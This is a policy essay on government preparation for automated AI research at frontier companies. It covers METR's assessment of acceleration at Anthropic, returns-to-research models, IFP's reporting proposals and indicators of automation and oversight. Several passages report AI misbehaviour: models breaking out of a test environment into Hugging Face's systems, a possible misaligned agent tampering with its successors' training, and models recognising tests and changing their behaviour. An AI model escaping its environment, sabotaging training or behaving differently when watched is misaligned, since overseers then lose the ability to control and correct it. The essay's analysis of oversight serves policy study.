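# How governments can prepare for automated AI research: reporting rules, public expertise and risk plans

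## What automated AI research is and why governments lack sight of it

Automated AI research is AI research and development done partly or entirely by AI systems. It happens mainly inside frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. For most of the field's history, people did every step of the work, but by mid-2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading companies. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave March 2028 as the company's target for an automated AI researcher. This matters to governments because the pace of AI progress, and people's control over it, may come to depend on work that almost nobody outside those companies can observe.

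### How companies build a frontier model

To build a frontier model, developers first assemble data: text, code, images and, increasingly, material generated by other models. In pre-training, which can take three months or more, the model learns to predict this data. Post-training then makes the model useful, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. Staff test the model for ability and unsafe behaviour throughout the process, then decide whether to deploy it.

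Researchers run many experiments around the large training runs. A researcher thinks of a change (a cleaner dataset, say, or a cheaper training method), writes the code and tests for it, fixes bugs and, if the change works, merges it into the main run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorts this work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The phases contain more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement.

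AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, writing and running code as they go. They are now used in all six phases, though very unevenly. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase, research and infrastructure code was the largest category at the start of 2026. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown markedly by August, while high-level planning remained a tiny share. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes an example of the work. A routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the job would normally have taken two to three days.

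The work that people still do is mostly decision-making: setting research priorities, judging which results to trust, and deciding whether to scale up, pause or release a system. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) uses the word "handoff" for the gradual passing of research work to AI agents, and divides that work into execution, review and decisions. It interprets the public evidence as showing that companies have handed over nearly all of the execution and most of the routine review, but have only begun to hand over decisions. Anthropic's own estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 is consistent with this, since "led" means that a person still supervised and approved the output.

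### The feedback loop

Much of the worry and hope about automated AI research comes from a feedback loop. AI systems that are good at AI research add to a company's research workforce, which then finds improvements sooner. Those improvements go into the next generation of AI systems, which are even better at research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, concentrates on the version of this loop that runs through software alone. Better chips take years of construction and manufacturing, but a better training method can help almost at once because the company immediately uses the improved model in its own research.

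Loops of this kind are not new. Engineers have long used better chips to run better chip-design software. But that software speeds up only part of an engineer's job. Chan and colleagues think AI could be different because each improvement could let it take over more research tasks and so speed up more of the process.

Several frictions slow this feedback loop. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Experiments need computing power and data, which don't automatically grow with the number of researchers. Some tasks may be hard to automate and delay the work that depends on them. Even very capable researchers, whether human or AI, have to wait for training runs that can take months. How much these frictions offset the loop is an empirical question, and estimates of the resulting acceleration differ widely.

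Partial automation is the present state, in which AI agents do much of the research work while people choose the goals and make the large decisions. Under full automation, AI systems would do everything, including choosing the research direction and approving the next training run. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Full automation would not necessarily cause one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, thinks it possible that full automation would only keep capabilities growing at their current rate. Epoch AI points out that an explosion could also happen before full automation, because AI help that falls well short of it may already speed up research substantially. Some of the dangers don't require an explosion. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the risk of losing control of AI agents could begin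 to materialise at today's pace of progress, simply because companies are giving the agents more authority.

### What could go well, and what could go wrong

The possible benefits are large. Faster AI progress could bring medical cures, new manufacturing techniques and other benefits of AI years or decades sooner. OpenAI also expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper and therefore more widespread. Automated researchers can also work on safety. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-based agents worked on an open problem in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. The problem was roughly whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about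 $18,000 of computing power. The result is only a promising demonstration, because it did not transfer cleanly to full-size models and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Still, it is a reason to be careful about treating automated research as purely a hazard, because a rule that slowed all of it would also slow safety research.

One danger is that AI advances harmful capabilities faster than defences. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Chan and colleagues, who give this example, are more hopeful about cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both largely digital and might keep pace with each other. However, in the first weeks of an Anthropic project to find flaws in important software, a single model found more than ten thousand serious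 vulnerabilities, and patching them fast enough became the hard part.

Human oversight could also weaken. At Anthropic, for example, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Most flags may well be false alarms, so the small number doesn't by itself show that oversight is poor. But people see only the records that AI systems pass to them, and Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well these human reviewers perform. If a misaligned agent (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) went undetected, it could tamper with the training of its successors. Agents have already acted outside their bounds, most visibly in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face,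 a company that hosts AI models.

The remaining danger is that power becomes concentrated in a few hands. Courts, legislatures, rival firms and rival states can check one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. A state with a modest lead in cyber operations might use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive, and rivals who expected this might act first. Within a country, a company whose private models were far ahead of anything on sale could gain unmatched economic power or influence over officials. IFP calls these risks speculative, which seems fair because they require a large, lasting gap in capability, and rivals may catch up before the leader can benefit from one.

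### Why outsiders see so little

Companies use their most capable systems internally before they release them, if they release them at all. One of the two models that breached Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release to the public. Outsiders could not have tested it or read a safety report on it, and they learned what it could do because of the breach.

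IFP found that companies are not required to disclose most of the information that would show how far AI research has been automated. California and New York require frontier companies to publish their safety frameworks, but neither state requires anything specific to automated research. Companies otherwise decide what to share and how to measure it. OpenAI reports how many workdays of agent effort its research staff use for each human workday, while Anthropic reports the share of its work that Claude leads. These figures cannot be converted into each other, so outsiders cannot tell which company is further along.

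Outside reviews help, but companies can limit what the public learns from them. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, see internal data and interview staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing exactly what is speeding up Anthropic's AI development would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His concern is a serious argument against full publication, but a much weaker one against confidential disclosure to a government.

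The companies do not defend the public's lack of visibility into their work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, starts from the premise that the public cannot see what happens inside these labs. OpenAI wants the law to require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself.

### The July 2026 letter and IFP's answer

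On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed it as companies.

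Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the open letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* on the blog thezvi. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society may need the option to buy time. They also wrote that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In an interview for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

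The letter's signatories know the work at first hand, and many are senior. But according to a rough tally carried by thezvi, they made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, so the letter is weak evidence of what other staff think. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, complained that the wording was far too soft. Vague wording probably made more people willing to sign, but it also meant the letter didn't tell governments how to carry out its request.

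In August, IFP published a report that breaks the letter into three claims and assesses each. IFP found empirical support for the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research, although it is less clear how much acceleration would follow. It considered the claim that automation would pose serious risks plausible, but said the risks are hard to measure. IFP said the third claim, that an option to "pace" is a good response, depends on what pacing means, which the letter did not define. In IFP's own version, government and industry would identify in advance which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would move its computing power and staff towards safety research, society's defences or the wider use of existing AI. Progress under such a regime might still be much faster than today's.

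IFP drew up 23 preparatory measures in seven areas, including reporting rules, chip export controls and talks with China. Each measure had to target only serious and irreversible harms, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worth doing even if the feared risks never appear. It also had to avoid penalising the more cautious companies and countries, or creating a regulator that is easy to misuse. IFP's motive is partly political. It fears that without a plan, a frightening incident could push legislators into crude measures such as a ban on new data centres.

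By September, it looked more likely that there would be no new rules at all. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Amodei called for regulation and a broader slowdown, while President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely.

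### Reporting, state capacity and a risk plan

Three of IFP's areas concern what a government needs before it can sensibly decide whether to slow anything: reports from the companies, state capacity (people with the skill, access and authority to judge those reports) and a plan for what to do if the reports are alarming. Each depends on the one before, though the order is not strict, because designing the reporting also takes expertise. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to set up a task force to write the reporting standard. CAISSI is the late-2026 name of the Commerce Department's AI centre, which appears in IFP's August report as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

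Suppose a government wants to act once AI agents start approving large training runs without a human decision. If companies report nothing, no official will know when this happens. If companies report but no one at the agency understands the work, a company can truthfully say that a person signs off every run, and the agency will not think to ask whether that person ever rejects one. If skilled officials find out but have no plan, they will be working out their response while the agents start the next run.

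## Whether the evidence justifies acting now

Preparing for automated AI research takes money, staff and political attention that a government could use elsewhere. Whether to start now depends on how much AI is already speeding up AI research, and on whether that speed-up is likely to reinforce itself. The evidence on the first question is fairly good but comes mostly from one company. Predictions about the second come from a simple model whose inputs nobody has measured well.

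### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. According to the list of materials that thezvi reprinted, they saw unreleased models' scores on benchmarks (standardised tests), historical data on training efficiency, figures on computing power and headcount, internal surveys, and the company's spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive to share.

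METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers only tasks with a clear goal and a result that someone can check. METR is less sure how much faster the models are improving at vaguer work, such as choosing a research direction.

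The most concrete number behind this estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for combining many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the old rate, the past year's progress would have taken about two years.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a figure METR considers very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution still comes from assisting people. METR understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts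 of model training on its own, but ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and because one person's productivity is different from a company's pace. If the polls were roughly right, a twelvefold gain for individuals would have produced only a twofold gain for the company, which would suggest that something other than staff effort holds research back.

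METR's figure could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because Anthropic's index favours tasks that are easy to verify, or because the company's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow and makes a poor baseline. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because gains on the index have sometimes understated gains in real use.

Anthropic's redactions, which include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, make the evidence harder to judge. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it as a whole, and METR's team disagreed among themselves. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. There are some reasons to do so. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, though they give it free use of their models, and thezvi noted that its team had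 not expected to find a substantial acceleration. METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public version understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### What the public benchmarks show

Public data give a less dramatic picture. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to the history of four capability measures, then checked which curve best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the researchers attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which spread from 2024. On the Epoch AI index, the best available score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. That was well before AI agents were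 doing much of the research at leading companies, so a change in training methods is the more natural explanation.

For automated research, the relevant evidence would be another speed-up since the earlier acceleration, but IFP reported that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent one. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, so a doubling at Anthropic would come on top of that acceleration.

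Several explanations could reconcile the two sets of data. One is that Epoch AI's index misses unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October 2026, and Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, argued that the acceleration is visible only when such models are included. Their omission can't explain the whole difference, because Anthropic had already estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration before METR added the newest models and arrived at 1.9. Catching up may explain some of the rest. Benjamin Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been lagging on Epoch AI's index, and a company that starts behind can temporarily improve faster than the frontier without speeding up the frontier itself. Todd also suggested chance and an unusually large increase in training compute, but METR has since ruled out faster growth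 in training compute as the cause of the acceleration.

So a doubling at Anthropic on checkable tasks is likely, but a doubling across the whole industry is unproven. METR has not published a comparable study of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or any Chinese company.

### Returns to research effort

A doubled pace would be important but manageable if it rose no further. The larger worry is that the feedback loop would keep raising the pace. Economists describe this possibility using the returns to research effort, or r, which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research labour doubles.

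Suppose AI does all the research and r is 1.5, meaning that each doubling of the research workforce yields one and a half doublings in software quality. Because the workforce is itself software, this improvement provides more or better researchers on the same chips. The first doubling therefore leads to more than one further doubling, and progress speeds up. If r is 1, each doubling leads to just one more and the pace stays constant. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the last and progress slows.

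Chan and colleagues write the model as follows:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of effective research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour adds, after allowing for researchers who duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation gives the growth rate of software quality, where c is a constant:

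$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, that is, only if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

Chan and colleagues take their values from earlier work by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Starting from that rate, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about eight and a half doublings, or roughly 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

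This result is quite sensitive to r. If β is 1 and r is 1.9, the top of the range, the tenfold pace arrives in about nine months, after software has become 13 times better. If r is 1.2, the bottom of the range, it takes about two and a half years and requires software to become 100,000 times better. Nobody knows whether improvements on that scale are possible. Computational and physical limits must eventually push r below 1, so at the low end of the range progress could run into those limits long before it reached a tenfold pace.

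These calculations start from the point when AI research is fully automated, which has not happened yet. They also start from today's pace of progress, so they leave out any jump when AI systems first replace the human workforce, which could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. If a researcher's day of work takes about 500,000 tokens, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower.

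The estimates of r are weak. Their 90% credible intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so an r below 1 remains plausible in two of the three subfields. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers, which is a crude proxy. A more serious problem is that the data come from years in which computing power grew very quickly. Some of the progress credited to researchers probably came from the extra compute, or would have been impossible without it, which makes the estimates too high. But most of the estimates also leave out improvements made after pre-training and treat a much more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, which makes them too low. An r above 1 seems more likely than not, but not by enough to rely on.

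### What could hold progress back

The 17-month figure also assumes that no other bottleneck appears. Chan and colleagues consider four frictions, one of which, diminishing returns, is already included in r. The other three are much harder to quantify: limits on compute and data, tasks that are difficult to automate, and slow training runs.

Compute may be the most serious bottleneck, because a software feedback loop has to run its experiments on a roughly fixed stock of chips. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs to be informative, the limited data available imply that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Software alone might produce one if small experiments reliably predict what works at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, but some methods help only large models. Companies could use their own records to settle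 much of this question.

Data limits vary by subject. After 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, reinforcement learning can replace that text. AI research is similar because an agent can test a change and measure the result. In biology, feedback often comes from slow and expensive experiments. An intelligence explosion might therefore make AI systems vastly better at AI research and programming while their other abilities lag behind.

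Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. If AI does 95% of the work a thousand times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole job is only about 20 times faster. A theoretical study cited by Chan and colleagues found that sufficiently fast automation can overcome this bottleneck, but it covered the automation of hardware research as well as software research. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

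Training time could also limit the pace of progress. At ten times today's pace, the field would make two and a half years' worth of progress at the current rate during a single three-month training run. Companies could hardly sustain that pace by waiting for a new model each time, so they would have to shorten the runs or repeatedly improve the same model after pre-training. Both are possible, but it is unclear how far either can go.

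METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. This finding is useful because METR had access to records that Chan and colleagues did not. But METR's view changed several times during the assessment, and it says it is not confident in the result. Finding no such bottlenecks over 12 months is also a much weaker claim than 17 months of accelerating progress after full automation.

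### The case for low-regret measures

If AI research is fully automated as early as some forecasts suggest, a government that waits for conclusive evidence before preparing will probably be too late. Forecasts range from about 2028, the date given by leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic, to 2032, by which time AI handles over 99% of research tasks in METR's simple model. Hiring scarce experts, setting up secure ways to share information and writing flexible legal powers take years.

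Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, base their strategy on this timing problem. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend generously on the ability to regulate well later. They assume that transformative AI, with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, has a real chance of arriving within ten years, and that its capabilities, benefits and risks are deeply uncertain. They also assume that a technology with such large military uses will inevitably need some government oversight, and that the necessary institutions take years to build.

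One argument against writing detailed rules too early is that they can quickly become obsolete. In 1992 the US government regulated home taping, but the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Information and expertise are less likely to go out of date.

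Winter and Bullock go further than most advocates of preparation. They argue that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit, since even a 5% chance of helping with such an important transition would justify the cost. This is the weakest part of their essay, because the same reasoning would justify nearly any programme with a small chance of helping and so doesn't show which to fund first. The essay also leaves other authors to defend the first assumption. The more modest version of the argument is for measures whose cost is small compared with the harm they might prevent.

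The five criteria IFP set for its own proposals can be used to find such low-regret measures. The table applies them to a rule requiring frontier companies to report confidentially to the government on risks from their internal use of AI, and to a ban on new data centres, the kind of crude response IFP wants to avoid.

| IFP's criterion | Confidential reporting rule | Ban on new data centres |
|---|---|---|
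| Targets serious, irreversible harm | Yes, if the rule covers only frontier companies and severe risks | No. It restricts computing for every purpose |
| Leaves the spread of existing AI alone | Yes. Customers see no difference | No. Serving more users takes more computing power |
| Worth doing if the risks are unlikely | Yes. Officials still learn about security incidents and new capabilities | No. The country loses the economic benefits and gains little safety |
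| Fair to cautious companies and countries | Mostly. Open companies already do much of the work | No. Rivals abroad keep building, and firms with existing data centres keep their lead |
| Hard to misuse | Mostly. Officials gain information but no power to block research | No. Officials could grant exemptions to favoured companies |

The reporting rule is easier to justify partly because it would require little work from companies. Winter and Bullock estimate that an abandoned Biden-era reporting proposal would have required about five frontier developers to send one email every few months. A more useful rule would cost more and create a collection of trade secrets that spies would want to steal. Its cost would still be small compared with what the companies spend on research.

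However, the criteria are much more useful for choosing preparations than for deciding whether to slow AI down. Any rule strong enough to slow AI substantially would be costly if the risks never appeared, so it would fail IFP's third test almost by definition. The test is reasonable if the aim is to find measures that people with different forecasts can accept, but failing it doesn't show that a stronger measure is wrong. Someone who thinks the danger is likely and close should be willing to accept the cost of guarding against it.

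### Institutions as the brake

Some critics think that people worried about an explosion are focusing on the wrong part of the process. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is a transformative technology, but expect its effects on society to be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by progress in capabilities. Two of them had developed this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. It compares AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet rather than to a separate, superintelligent species.

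*The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026) summarises an example that Kapoor and colleagues take from medicine. AI may greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. On this view, METR could be entirely right about Anthropic, and r could be well above 1, while the outside world changed far more slowly. Governments would then have more time than the curves imply. They would do better to reform slow institutions and build resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

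This is a strong argument about the benefits of AI and its effects on jobs and the economy, but it is weaker for some of the harms. A hospital has to approve a new drug before using it, whereas an attacker needs nobody's approval to use a new cyber weapon. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so without any organisation having to adopt them first. If beneficial uses generally need more institutional change than harmful ones, slow institutions could make a sudden jump in capabilities more dangerous.

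The two sides disagree less about practical steps than it first appears. Kapoor and colleagues are founding a research organisation whose work will include gathering evidence on whether AI can improve itself recursively. Company reports would help provide that evidence, and IFP's plan already includes investment in resilience. The two sides still disagree about how urgent the matter is and whether governments should ever try to control the pace of development.

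### Leaving it to the companies

The White House has preferred to let companies police themselves on safety. The case for this is stronger than President Trump's dismissal of the risks suggests. Governments have often regulated new technologies badly. Winter and Bullock, who favour preparation, concede that heavy regulation of nuclear energy probably contributed to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, because it kept a cleaner source of power expensive. Reporting rules can also expand, since an agency that begins by collecting information may later want the power to act on it. And large companies can afford the paperwork more easily than their smaller rivals.

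Supporters of self-policing can also point to METR's assessment. No law required Anthropic to open its records for 11 weeks, and METR called the access unprecedented. A compulsory inspection might have produced less cooperation and worse information.

But the same episode shows the limits of relying on goodwill. Anthropic chose the timing and what the public could read, and it could decline to repeat the exercise. Its earlier public report had understated the acceleration, and this came to light only because an outside reviewer had access to the private evidence. The other companies have not had to do the same. If the information is valuable when one company volunteers it, governments have a good case for collecting at least a confidential version from all of them.

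Winter and Bullock also address people who normally trust markets. Hardly anyone, they note, thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. They argue that if AI becomes comparably important to national security, the government will step in whatever its current philosophy, and is more likely to do so clumsily if it is unprepared. This argument is hard to answer for anyone who expects very powerful AI, but it won't persuade someone who expects progress to level off.

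### Slowing down now

Others think that preparation is far too little. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei urged the AI industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. He named AI's growing ability to build its successors as the main driver of recent progress. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call.

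The argument for slowing now rests largely on the same timing problem that motivates preparation. If progress feeds on itself, the time left to respond shrinks as the evidence improves. A new reporting office doesn't change how quickly a company trains its next model, and METR found no obvious obstacle that would by itself slow Anthropic over the coming year. Some of the people asking for a slowdown run the companies concerned, so they have seen the evidence that everyone else lacks. Because thezvi regards human extinction as a likely result if full automation arrives very soon, it considers stopping the companies a reasonable option.

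Amodei's essay appeared in the middle of METR's assessment, and METR still put Anthropic at about twice its earlier pace in October. Six weeks is too short to judge a change of policy, but the finding fits the complaint in the July open letter that no company can slow down alone, because its competitors would pass it. For this reason, a voluntary slowdown is likely to fail unless companies can check that the others are keeping to it.

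A compulsory slowdown in the United States would restrain American competitors but not foreign ones. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in democracies would reduce the long-run chance of catastrophe, since authoritarian states would almost certainly continue developing it. They also note that advanced AI might prevent some disasters, such as a pandemic. These objections are weaker against a short or internationally agreed slowdown than against a permanent national one. Their strength also depends on how far behind foreign competitors are.

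Present evidence supports preparation more strongly than a mandatory slowdown, because justifying a slowdown requires much more confidence that r is above 1 and that the resulting acceleration would be dangerous. A slowdown would also depend on that preparation, since officials don't currently know which activities they would need to slow or whether a company had complied.

Congress could subpoena Anthropic immediately, without passing a new law. The writer Kelsey Piper has suggested a subpoena, and thezvi wants lawmakers to use one to obtain the full version of METR's report. If Congress kept the material confidential, lawmakers could examine the evidence on bottlenecks without giving rival developers the road map that Anthropic is worried about.

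## What to measure inside AI companies

Governments mainly want to know how much AI is speeding up research at AI companies and whether people still understand and control that research. The easiest figures to collect, such as the amount of code researchers produce, are hard to interpret because their link to research progress is uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledged when it published some of its own figures in September 2026.

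*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators for these purposes. It defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap, because agents produce more work to check and the company may employ fewer people to check it. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for review. A measure of automation alone therefore doesn't show whether a company is losing control.

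The table covers six of the 14 indicators. The others need more explanation.

| Indicator | What the company counts | What it reveals | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks | AI scores on set tasks, such as replicating a paper or choosing which idea to test | Early warning that AI could take over the work | Real research is messier, and answers can leak into training data |
| Trials against people | Results of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still add anything | The result depends on how skilled the people are and which tasks they get |
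| Compute efficiency | The yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score | The pace of progress itself | It doesn't separate AI's contribution from other causes |
| Misalignment tests | How often a model deceives, cheats or sabotages in a test | How much watching the model needs | Models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour |
| Defects in AI output | The share of AI-written code and analysis that proves faulty, by type of human review | Whether the review works | Companies define defects differently, and some defects stay hidden |
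| Headcount | Researchers on each team and the spread of their performance | Whether AI is replacing people, and how many remain to check it | Hiring can keep rising until automation is nearly complete |

### How much of the work AI does

Epoch AI's automation levels describe how independently AI does a task. At AL0, AI has no part in it, and AL1 and AL2 cover more limited help. At AL3 ("collaborates"), AI does large pieces of the task under close direction from a person, who makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At AL4 ("leads"), AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. At AL5, AI would find a problem, work out a solution, build and test it, and deploy it, all without human involvement.

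In September 2026 Anthropic published three measurements: how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. For the first, it used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its work on Epoch AI's scale. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, Mint reported. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Anthropic found no AL5 work in any area it measured.

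At AL3 people still direct the work closely, so the larger figure does not mean that Anthropic has automated 90% of its research. The boundary between AL4 and AL5 has a different weakness. It depends on whether a person approves the result, and approval can be a formality. A company could avoid reporting any AL5 work by keeping someone in place to approve everything.

An average can also hide lines of research that AI already runs almost alone. Suppose a company has 100 lines of research, each with 100 tasks. If AI leads 26 tasks in every line, the company's overall figure is 26%, and people still do much of the work in each line. If AI leads every task in 26 lines and none in the other 74, the overall figure is still 26%, but those 26 lines can produce improvements with people only supervising. Overall shares, the only kind Anthropic has published, don't distinguish between these cases.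 Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research therefore want companies to report automation levels for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

OpenAI counts agents' working time instead. Before June 2026, agents in its research organisation worked less total time than humans. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and by October 5.7. This ratio shows how heavily researchers use agents, but an agent can spend a whole day on an approach that fails. Very large projects distort the ratio further. To solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need at least 3,500 years to get through the text those agents generated.

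Even one company's figures may not be comparable from month to month. OpenAI's September figure was per day of human labour, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes the later figure as agent time per researcher per calendar day. If researchers work five days out of seven, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per working day. Agent use would then have risen by almost 160% since August, rather than about 85%.

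As a measure, spending on agents has the same limits as agent time, and it also depends on prices. The median OpenAI researcher's agent use was worth about $2,400 a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from $11,000 to $23,000. OpenAI values this use at the prices it charges customers, so a price cut would lower the figure even if the agents did the same work.

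Capital share puts this spending in the context of the whole research budget. It is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing:

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{computing costs for research}}{\text{total research spending}} \times 100$$

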